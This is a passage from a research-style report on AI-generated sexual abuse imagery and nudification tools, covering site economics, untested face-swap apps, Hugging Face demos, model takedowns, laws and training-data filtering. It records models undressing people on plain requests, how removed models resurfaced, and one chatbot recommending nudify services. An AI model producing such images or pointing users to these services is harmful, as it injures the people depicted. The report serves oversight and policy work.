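The number of still images then rose again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the 4,586 still images rather than the combined total, so the 40% rise doesn't include videos. The half-year count had not yet exceeded the total for all of 2024. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

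All these figures cover only what analysts found and confirmed. Totals based on reports from the public and companies are much larger but use looser definitions. Kamachee and colleagues cite 67,000 reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, but these include other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming guides.

Children also report sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. The British service Report Remove received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the images may have come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

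In its releases, IWF doesn't name the models used to make the material. The surge in videos came in the year Wan 2.1 appeared, and one offender quoted by IWF was delighted by how "uncensored" the technology was and by the ability to fine-tune it. Both facts are consistent with open weights playing a large role. However, other video models also improved in 2025, and one offender's remark can't show what share of the 3,443 videos came from a downloaded model.

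## From model to app: tools for people without technical skill

People who asked for sexual images on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied depended on strangers with the skills and hardware to make them. A nudification app lets its customers get such images without persuading anyone or learning how a model works.

### What an app maker adds

Running a model at home takes hardware that many people don't own. An app maker runs the model on a server, so the customer can use an ordinary phone. The app also replaces the model's settings and written prompts with an upload button and a menu. The app maker then needs a way to collect payments and to reach customers, through advertisements, search results or people paid to promote the app. All of this lets many more people use the model, even though the model itself is no better.

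Apps had this effect before large image generators came out. DeepNude, an undressing app, had more than 95,000 active users in the 2010s, according to Ding and colleagues.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined where online posts send people who want such images in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). It found that 4chan users mostly directed each other to guides and free software to run at home. On X, it found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudification sites. People seem to choose the kind of tool that suits their skills and willingness to pay, since someone who can make unlimited images for free at home has little reason to buy them one at a time. However, nobody has surveyed the customers to find out how many could have installed a model themselves.

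### Twenty nudification websites

In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) provide the closest look at what these businesses sell. They collected site names from campaign groups and "top nudifying apps" articles, and examined the 20 still online in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would, from the landing page to deleting the account. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to send anyone's picture to such a site, so their findings describe what the sites advertised rather than what they delivered.

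Eighteen sites offered automatic undressing, one swapped faces, and one passed the photograph to a human "expert" who used AI tools. Nine would also depict the person in a sexual act. Nineteen specialised in images of women. Ten said in their terms of service that the person pictured must consent, and seven of those also told the customer so before making an image, but none checked whether the person had consented.

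The average price at the cheapest paid level was $0.31 an image, and prices ranged from $0.06 to $1. The site that used human experts charged $20, about 65 times the average, which gives some idea of how much automation has cut the cost. Eight sites made nude images for free but blurred them or covered them with a large watermark. Regulators often propose watermarks as a safeguard, but seven sites sold their removal as part of their most expensive subscription.

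The sites relied heavily on ordinary internet companies. Customers could sign in with Google on 12 of them, Discord on four and Apple on three. Eight offered PayPal and seven took credit cards. Cryptocurrency was the most common payment method, accepted on 17 sites by one count in the paper and 16 by another, and five sites accepted only cryptocurrency.

ISD found a similar pattern in its much larger survey of 181 sites in March 2026. The internet company Cloudflare delivered or protected 104 of them. Among payment companies, PayPal's name appeared on 20 sites and Square's on 39, but ISD didn't check whether those payments worked. ISD examined 28 sites by hand and found that some card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for card companies to notice what they are helping to sell. It found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew about these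 customers.

Even the people who run the sites may not need much skill. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold access to their model through an API, for between $20 and $299, so that buyers could offer nudification on their own sites. ISD examined 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that apparently shared an operator. The number of sites is therefore a poor guide to the number of businesses, and an even poorer guide to the number of models.

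AI nudifier businesses make a significant but probably not enormous amount of money. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole trade makes up to $36 million a year.

### Traffic and advertising

Several organisations have estimated how many people visit nudification sites. Graphika's count dates from 2023. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* covered 31 sites in May 2025, and the news site Indicator tracked ten leading ones that October.

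| Source | Period | Sites | Monthly traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| ISD | May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million visits |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Over 40 million unique visitors |

The market may have grown since 2023, as ISD infers from the increase, but the 2026 survey also covered five times as many sites as Graphika's. It included general image editors, video generators and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, so some of the 40 million visitors probably had harmless purposes. The total also counts a person who visited three sites as three visitors.

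The differences in definition can be large. ISD's ten busiest sites received 161 million visits in three months, about 54 million a month, which is roughly five times the figure for Indicator's ten. Indicator's comparison over time is a better guide to growth, and shows a rise of only 4% in six months. One of its sites more than doubled its earlier monthly average, so the others probably lost visits. This looks more like a steady market whose customers move between sites than a rapidly growing one.

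ISD also estimated how people reached the ten busiest sites it studied between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the visits, 52.5% were direct, meaning the visitor did not come from another page. Search engines accounted for 25%, links on other websites for 16.1%, social media for 3.6% and display advertisements for 2.7%. Among social platforms, YouTube led to the most visits (1.82 million), followed by X (1.3 million). One person may account for many visits.

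Social media probably matters more than the 3.6% figure suggests, because the data show only the last step before each visit, not how people first heard of the site. Someone who sees a site in a YouTube video and types in the address the next day counts as a direct visitor, as does a regular customer who first arrived through an advertisement months ago.

Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudification tools on Meta's platforms during 2025, including at least 9,156 from 10 September onwards. Later research by Graphika, which Patane describes in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, found about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that had promoted a single service more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026. Patane checked the ten busiest accounts in one week and found that their posts got little or no response, so many of the promotional posts may have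 reached almost nobody.

Promoters also tried to influence search results. According to Patane, they planted PDF files on dozens of government and university websites, which search engines tend to trust, and used an AI platform to write articles designed to rank highly on Google. When ISD searched for nudification apps on Google, Bing and Yahoo, all three returned links to them on the first page. ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of the apps, and all six refused, although Patane saw one of them, Grok, recommend services in replies on X.

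Many of the promoters don't own a site or a model. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied had affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from each new customer. One prominent service says its affiliates have earned $2.6 million, a figure that Patane could not verify. These programmes let people make money by finding new users without doing any technical work, and give them a financial reason to look beyond the forums where skilled users gather.

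### Face-swap apps that don't mention nudity

Apple and Google both ban nudification apps from their stores, but early in 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens there. After the group's second round of tests, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The apps in that round had 483 million downloads combined, but many had other uses, so the total is a poor measure of how many people made nude images. ISD still found nudification apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none by June.

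Searches of this kind only catch apps that advertise what they do. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, looked at apps that present themselves as harmless entertainment. They searched both stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps, 210 in each. They tested the 155 that worked and let users put any face on any body in a still picture. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that covered men and women with light and dark skin.

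| Result | Apple | Google | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 of 155 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Blocked all four | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The 70% applies only to the tested apps, not to all 420. Of the rest, 82 had no face-swap feature, 50 allowed swaps only into pictures the developer supplied, and others crashed or had disappeared from the store. None of the supplied pictures were nude, though 22 of the 50 apps included sexually suggestive ones. An app's failure to block a nude swap doesn't show that its developer intended abuse.

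Among the 16 apps that blocked some swaps, eight failed only on a picture of a person with dark skin. Someone who tests a filter with one photograph could easily miss that it protects some people and not others.

Daffalla and colleagues suggest that the stores' rules may explain the gap between them. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to prevent banned material, while Apple has no such specific rule. That is plausible, but the stores also carry different apps, and a single search term may have returned a different mix from each.

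Nothing on an app's store page helped predict whether the app was safe. None of the descriptions mentioned nudification, and popular apps were no safer than obscure ones. Apps whose terms of service prohibited sexual or abusive uses were no more likely than others to have a working filter. A store would therefore have to test an app to find out whether it was safe.

Most of the app makers could add a filter that users can't remove, because their apps process pictures on the maker's server. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 worked this way and 17 processed the pictures on the phone. Packaging a model as an app therefore restores some of the control that the model's original developer gave up, but gives it to the app maker. The 30 apps that blocked every swap show that some app makers use this control.

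### Free demos on Hugging Face

People can also use many models without paying or installing anything. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try a model in a browser. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin published three tests of these pages in *Unmoderated by Design*, a paper for the European non-profit AI Forensics.

The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture. The review covered only code written by each Space's author, so it could have missed safeguards inside the model or on an outside service.

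In the second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin directly tested nine models that powered the leading image-editing Spaces. They asked each one, in a single plain sentence, to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did so. They made only one attempt per model but used no tricks, so many of these models evidently had no effective safeguard of their own to make up for the missing filters.

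For the third test, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces that looked functional but returned an error message to everyone. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They used another language model to classify the requests and checked a sample by hand. The model classified 73% as sexual. Of these, 83% (about 650, or 60% of all requests) were to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. The model classified 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, as targeting a minor. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, though the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real.

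The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as sexual. It is probably a lower bound for Spaces that do advertise this way, but not for image editors in general. A new editor may attract people whose requests other tools have refused. The error message may also have led users to reword their requests and try again. Because the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The test shows that a general-purpose editor can attract many attempts at abuse within days, but the share could be very different elsewhere.

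Hugging Face's rules already prohibit sexual content made without consent. AI Forensics sent the company its findings before publishing *Unmoderated by Design* and included some of the company's feedback, but the report doesn't quote a reply. Two days after publication, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain how it reviews and approves such tools, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities.

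On 5 August, AI Forensics reported on the project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce NCII, and had used it to find Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run a similar check.

### Which models the apps contain

AI Forensics could trace Spaces to the models behind them. Commercial sites and phone apps mostly run their models on private servers, and studies of them establish much less about which models they use. Gibson and colleagues report that many of the 20 sites they studied mentioned being built on open-source models, but they give no count and name no model. ISD writes that such tools typically use Stable Diffusion or Flux, but its technical survey recorded web hosting, domain registration and payments, not models. Ding and Suresh cite earlier work to connect nudification services to open-source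 models. Daffalla and colleagues did not try to identify the model in any face-swap app.

It is still very likely that these businesses generally depend on released models. A site that charges a few cents an image is unlikely to have trained its own image generator, and a company with a closed model can cut off a customer who uses it to sell nudes. The timing also fits. Indicator reports that in 2023, the year after Stable Diffusion's release, girls in many countries began to discover that male classmates had made AI nudes of them, and it attributes this to general-purpose models.

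None of this connects a particular app to a particular release. DeepNude had users before Stable Diffusion existed, so an app can succeed with a small model built for the purpose. Some apps may also send pictures to a closed service with weak safeguards. Other sites resell access they buy from another site, and their owners may not know which model they are selling.

The images don't identify the model either, because the attribution by Cui and colleagues excluded altered photographs, which these apps typically produce. Investigators would need an operator's records or access to its server to establish which model an app used and when the app started using it. Without them, nobody can calculate the time between a model's release and its first use in a commercial nudification app.

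## What withdrawals and takedowns achieved

Developers have sometimes tried to withdraw models and code they had released, and hosts have deleted thousands of derivatives. Each removal is a rough test of how far the files had already spread and how much people depended on the original source.

| Withdrawal or deletion | Time in public first | What people could still get |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude, June 2019 | A few days | Cracked copies that included the trained model |
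| roop, after mid-2023 | At least two months | The program itself and its many forks |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | 22 months | Identical weights from other accounts |
| Likeness models on Civitai, May 2025 | Up to 30 months | More than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice, September 2025 | 10 days | A community copy of the code and models |

Acting quickly did not prevent copying. DeepNude and VibeVoice were each available for less than two weeks, and people kept both.

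### Developers who took their work back

The makers of DeepNude, the undressing app, withdrew it in late June 2019, after a news article drew so many visitors that their website crashed. "The probability that people will misuse it is too high," they wrote, according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. They offered refunds and told people not to share the program, but installed copies kept working.

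About a week later, The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) reported that people were passing around cracked copies of the $50 version. The app was supposed to download its trained model, about 2.1 gigabytes, from the makers' online storage after installation. The makers had switched that storage off, but the first users already had the files and bundled them with the copies. Other programmers had fixed bugs and removed the stamp that marked each picture as "fake". One Discord server devoted to the app had more than 20,000 members. Some of the copies contained malware, which was a drawback for casual users.

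GitHub took down several versions of DeepNude in July, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude*. MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* reports that one came from DeepNude's own makers. They had published the core algorithm after closing the app, so it is hard to call the closure a serious attempt at withdrawal.

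Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, later found a more convenient version, a free Telegram bot that it called an evolution of DeepNude. Users only had to send the bot a photograph, which they could do from a phone, according to Sensity's *Automating Image Abuse*. By the end of July 2020, 13 months after the withdrawal, they had targeted about 104,852 women. Nobody can say how many women the original app would have harmed if its makers had kept selling it, but the withdrawal did not stop others from making the technology cheaper and easier to use.

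The developer of roop, a program that swaps faces using one photo, closed the project after another developer with permission to edit it put a "problematic video" in its documentation. This happened while he was taking a break in July and August 2023, and nobody told him for two weeks. In a notice on the project page, he called this a complete breach of trust and wrote that he had neither the time nor the interest to oversee software with such ethical issues. He did not try to withdraw the program, and the notice begins, "Yes, you can still use this software." Roop lost a maintainer who had built in a check against nudity, and the developers of its forks continued their work.

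In August 2024 Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. It gave no public reason for the deletion, which came eight months after researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training data. The model remained available because other accounts already offered identical weights. Had every copy been removed, the adapters made for the model would have become useless too, which is why deleting a base model is in principle the most efficient removal. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until somebody changed the address, and people who had already downloaded the file would have been unaffected.

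Microsoft moved much faster with VibeVoice, a speech model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four voices. It released the model on 25 August 2025. According to the update log in brenth82's *VibeVoice* (2025), a copy of the community version, Microsoft had removed the code and models by 4 September, and other programmers made a backup that day. On 5 September Microsoft explained on its project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe these uses. If they were harmful, misuse began within 11 days of the release.

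Microsoft originally said that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". That wording survives in ivanrdg's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the project page from December 2025. No developer could have that confidence about weights that strangers had already downloaded. Microsoft later shortened the notice to say only that it had removed the speech code. Its page still links to the weights of the smaller of the two models. The maintainers of the community copy had promised within two days of making it to add their own fine-tuning code.

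The withdrawal influenced what Microsoft published next. On 3 December it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model that speaks in one voice at a time. Users choose from voices that Microsoft supplies as embeddings, and anyone who wants a different voice has to ask the company. Microsoft said it used embeddings to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to make the model respond faster. Users can therefore no longer supply a recording of somebody else, as they can with most voice-cloning systems. Anyone who already had the August model could still use it, so the restriction mostly affects people who arrived later or want the faster version.

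### GitHub's rule on deepfake tools

In spring 2024 GitHub proposed a ban on tools made for NCII or disinformation, and invited comments until 20 May. The discussion is recorded in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. The first commenter asked whether the rule would cover Stable Diffusion and the programs built around it. A GitHub employee replied that it would not, because these have general uses. GitHub would consider a project's stated purpose and context, much as it does to distinguish security research from malware used in live attacks. It would also allow "uncensored" models, unless they were made specifically for NCII or disinformation.

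The commenter thought this exemption would make the rule largely ineffective, because people make deepfakes with general tools. That is a good objection for images and video. The rule removes projects that advertise abuse, which are the ones a newcomer would find first, but a developer can keep the same code online by describing it more carefully.

DeepFaceLab was an obvious test of the rule, because its page sent users to MrDeepFakes for instructions. Its developer complained in the discussion that GitHub was going to remove the project in three days. GitHub replied that it did not want to lose the research and would keep the project if he made a few changes, including removing links to sites that distribute NCII. He objected that his links led only to the site's forum.

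The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, later announced that GitHub had removed DeepFaceLab. NCOSE had put GitHub on its annual list of companies it accuses of enabling exploitation, and its *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* credits the group's campaign for the new rule. But according to the article on About Deepfakes, people could still copy the project from GitHub in May 2025. GitHub may have removed the project and then restored it, or NCOSE may have been wrong.

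DeepFaceLab's developer also warned that the rule would drive such research underground and leave nobody with material for training deepfake detectors. He wrote that he had been working on a better face-replacement method and would now give it only to "VIP customers". If he kept to that, the rule prevented the public release of a stronger tool, which is arguably more than it achieved against the old one. Detection would suffer, but only to a limited extent, because developers can also train detectors on the output of tools that are already public.

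Ding and Suresh counted GitHub's deepfake projects the year after the rule took effect. Their count doesn't show whether the rule reduced the number, because there is no similar count from before it.

### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Financial pressure led Civitai to ban models of real people after years of reporting on abuse had failed to do so. Under pressure from payment processors, the site first stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Civitai is banning AI generated incest and diapers* reported. Card payments still ended on 20 May 2025. Three days later, the site banned models of real people altogether, also citing new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

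Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted their models. Users had already begun organising on Discord to save the models, and the announcement sped up their efforts. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter found these copies using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had recorded at least 50,000 deletions.

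After two months, people could still download about 5,000 of the 50,000 deleted models, a survival rate of roughly 10%. The true rate was probably higher, since the 5,000 included only models on one host and people were still uploading more.

In their 2026 forum study, Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual models that forum users linked to, or roughly 1,430, came through one archive. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted 99.6% of these models, and 63.0%, or about 900, had disappeared from their first host at least once. Forum users were still sharing them months after the ban.

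The hosts had never deleted the remaining 37%. They may have missed these models, or their rules may not have prohibited them. About 40% of the sexual models that forum users linked to did not depict a particular person, so Civitai's ban on real people's likenesses would not cover them. The similar shares suggest that the hosts had removed most of the likeness models on the list, but this is a guess because Cui and colleagues don't report how many of each type the hosts deleted.

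Hugging Face was slower to respond than Civitai. Its ban on non-consensual sexual content did not explicitly cover models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that when journalists sent the company links to models that broke its rules, it removed some and left others. One of those still online was a video model of an actress, and the model's description referred to a film she had made at 15. Transformer also found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and Hugging Face had not banned them.

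Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without waiting for reports by comparing its files' hashes with those in Wagner and Cetinic's list, which Civitai had recorded for each model. A hash is a string of characters calculated from a file's contents, so the comparison would have found exact copies under any name, but not altered ones.

### Whether a copy that is hard to find still matters

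Cui and colleagues conclude from the surviving models that deletion achieves little, so hosts should concentrate on preventing harmful uploads. This follows if the aim is to eliminate a model, but less clearly if the aim is to reduce the number of people who use it, since most people will not search very hard for a copy.

The re-uploaded Civitai models were much harder to find. They had names such as "Test model", and searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name did not bring them up, so users had to know about a separate index. On Civitai, by contrast, somebody looking for landscape models could come across a likeness model with sample pictures and download it on a whim. The Discord channel for the rescue effort had hundreds of members. That figure does not include everybody who used the models, but it gives some idea of how few people were willing to do the work of saving them.

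Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted sexual and celebrity content soon after Civitai did, also because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes makers of likeness models as running out of easy places to post them.

The best test of the ban would be to compare downloads of likeness models on Civitai with downloads of the copies on Hugging Face. The Civitai models had averaged about 430 downloads each by the end of 2024. If the copies averaged 20, for example, the ban would have prevented most casual use even though the files survived. Neither 404 Media nor Cui and colleagues give the average for the copies.

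Making tools harder to find also helps only if people have no easier substitute. Soon after DeepNude was withdrawn, its users had a free Telegram bot that worked on a phone. Someone who can no longer find an adapter trained on an actress may look elsewhere or give up, but someone who wants images of a classmate doesn't need an adapter, because a nudification app or a video model can make them from one photograph. Civitai's ban therefore probably did more to protect celebrities and influencers than private individuals.

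### Activity after MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) treated the two events as one intervention and asked whether activity fell elsewhere. They counted weekly posts on 4chan's request board and two other forums they don't name between November 2024 and September 2025.

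A plain before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because a whole forum can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. They therefore built a synthetic control for each deepfake section. This is a weighted mixture of other pornographic sections on the same forum, with the weights chosen so that the mixture tracks the deepfake section closely before the intervention. After it, the mixture serves as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise:

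effect in a given week = actual posts − posts predicted by the mixture

| Section | Average weekly difference in posts | Probability of so extreme a result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake section, first forum | +737 | 0.037 |
| "AI-generated", second forum | +103 | 0.020 |
| "Fakes", second forum | +17 | 0.535 |
| "Celebrities", second forum | −65 | 0.167 |
| Request board, 4chan | +3,294 | 0.100 |

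The probabilities come from repeating the calculation for every other section as though the intervention had targeted it. On the first forum, the deepfake section departed from its prediction more than any of the other 26 sections did from theirs, which gives a probability of 1 in 27, or 0.037. 4chan had only ten usable boards, so the lowest possible value was 0.100. The 4chan result is also weaker because the site was offline for 11 days in April, just before the intervention. Still, an extra 3,294 posts a week is a lot for a board that averaged about 10,300. In a random sample of 1,000 threads on that board, 86.1% opened with a request for AI-made sexual images of somebody.

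The study is good evidence that activity did not collapse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro go further and conclude that the pressure mainly moved people from one site to another. Some people surely did move. The first forum accepts only deepfakes of reasonably well-known adults, which made it a natural replacement for MrDeepFakes, and Ars Technica reported that other members had regrouped on Telegram.

But MrDeepFakes was too small to account for the increase, since only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos there. The first forum alone gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted, or roughly 2,560 over the 23 weeks after the intervention. Some people were counted twice, because anyone who returned after two months' absence counted as new. Even so, many must have come from elsewhere or had only watched before.

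Better tools are a likely cause of the growth. The first forum's deepfake section began to diverge from the synthetic control's prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote and about three weeks after Alibaba released Wan 2.1. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to a British deadline on 16 March. Improvements in AI video would produce the same pattern, and the synthetic control can't correct for them because the sections it draws on contain mostly ordinary pornography. The results therefore don't show that the law or the closure caused the growth.

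Closing MrDeepFakes removed the guide and the forum that DeepFaceLab's users had relied on. In 2019 that would have stopped many beginners, but by 2025 they could instead use a tool that needed only one photo.

The closure also did not reduce visits to nudification sites. The ten sites Indicator tracked had slightly more visits in October 2025 than six months before (*Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, 2025). A year later, the ten most popular sites had more than 38 million visits a month (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). That is far above Indicator's earlier figure, but the two lists of sites may differ.

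A seized site also leaves traces in search engines. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for the names of European members of parliament and found that Google still returned 47 results from a large deepfake site more than a month after the authorities had seized it. The images were gone, but anyone who looked up these politicians could see that a deepfake site had listed them.

### Laws on images, platforms and tools

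Most of the laws deal with an image after somebody has made it. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes publishing NCII a federal crime, whether the picture is real or AI-made. It also gives services that host users' content new removal duties (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025, *2025 Take It Down Act*). Platforms had a year to prepare, so the duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request began only in May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on the forums, but their data end eight months before that duty began, so their study measured only the effect of the law's passage.

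The Act does little to restrict the tools used to make intimate images. Its 48-hour takedown rule applies only to the images themselves, so it doesn't require a host to remove a likeness adapter. In July 2025 Transformer noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making NCII. Arkansas added its own law on sexual deepfakes, Act 827, that year, but a state has little power over a pseudonymous programmer or a website run from abroad.

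The United Kingdom regulated platforms first. Under its Online Safety Act, sites had to assess the risk of illegal content by 16 March 2025, and Ofcom has since sent formal demands for information to 4chan and one of the other forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 British rules also required removal within 48 hours. To address tools, the government included an offence in a bill in 2025 covering AI models made to generate CSAM, and in mid-2026 it was planning to ban nudification apps by the end of the year.

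The European Union's ban on such tools took effect on 2 December 2026, as an addition to the AI Act. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and also covers CSAM. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A provider can stay on the market if its system has adequate safeguards. The European Commission's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and detecting abuse (Bot Mutiny, *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

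On the first morning, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification sites from Germany and Italy. They had tested all ten with an AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected the picture for its content, eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution was asking users to confirm they had consent.

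The test is not fully conclusive, because the woman in the picture did not exist and the law protects identifiable people. The sites probably had no hidden check that would have recognised a real person, but nobody can be sure without uploading a real person's picture. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process pictures or create a legal exemption for tests with donated photographs. A first-day result is also weak evidence about enforcement, which had barely begun. Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

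Eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU, where fines are hard to collect. About 6.3 million of their 38 million monthly visits came from the EU, so blocking every EU visit would cut their traffic by roughly a sixth. The ban could have a larger effect through the companies the sites rely on, such as Cloudflare and Google. Shultz and colleagues want hosts, app stores and payment firms to have a legal duty to check their customers. Civitai's experience suggests that this would work on businesses that need card payments, though Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its payment processor left.

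Evidence from earlier laws is discouraging. Shultz found that one in 14 female members of national parliaments in the EU appeared in deepfake pornography or had some association with it, compared with about one in 500 men. Exposure was no lower in countries with a specific law against deepfakes, which he blames on poor enforcement. Another possible reason is that most of the sites are abroad, so a law in the victim's country rarely reaches them. Countries where the problem was worse may also have been quicker to legislate.

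The EU ban's implications for the developers of released models are less clear. At least two of the ten sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The label is the sites' own, but it is the most direct evidence so far linking working nudification sites to a named release. The ban plainly covers the sites, since they offer a finished service. Alibaba, by contrast, published a general-purpose model that somebody else put to this use, and in October Shultz and colleagues were still urging the EU to extend the rules to the misuse of open-weight models. The AI Act also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which leaves anyone who runs such a model at home to national criminal law.

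## Safeguards built into the weights

Takedowns and laws mostly deal with people who already have a model. A developer can also make the model less useful for abuse before anyone downloads it.

People who run a model at home can ignore safeguards that are released with its weights but not built into them, such as a licence or the separate filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.x.

Other safeguards are part of the model. The developer can remove sexual pictures from the training data, so that the model never learns to draw them, or alter the finished weights to remove the ability. Everyone who downloads the model gets these changes. Undoing them requires further training, which takes suitable pictures, hardware and some skill. But only one person has to do this if that person publishes the result.

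### What LAION-5B contained

LAION-5B, the dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion models, is a list of more than five billion web links with captions. According to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), the dataset's makers tried to clean it by removing known CSAM using hash comparisons and keyword searches. They also scored the images for explicit content, which developers could use to filter the dataset further.

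This cleaning missed some CSAM. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected CSAM entries, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. His tools included PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that recognises copies of known illegal images. In August 2024 LAION released a corrected version that removed 2,236 links matching lists from child-protection groups.

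The correction mattered to the children in those pictures, but it probably changed little about what image generators can do. Even 3,226 entries are fewer than one in a million. Image generators can also combine things that appear separately in their training data, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. LAION also could not correct models that people had already trained.

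### The Stable Diffusion 2 comparison

Stability AI used LAION's scores to filter adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, three months after version 1.x. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the derivatives of each generation on Civitai. The number of non-sexual derivatives is approximately the number of sexual ones divided by the reported ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives.

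| Model | Released | Sexual derivatives | Sexual per non-sexual derivative | Non-sexual derivatives (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

The gap was even larger in searches for sexual images, which returned 128 results for version 2, over 179,000 for version 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL.

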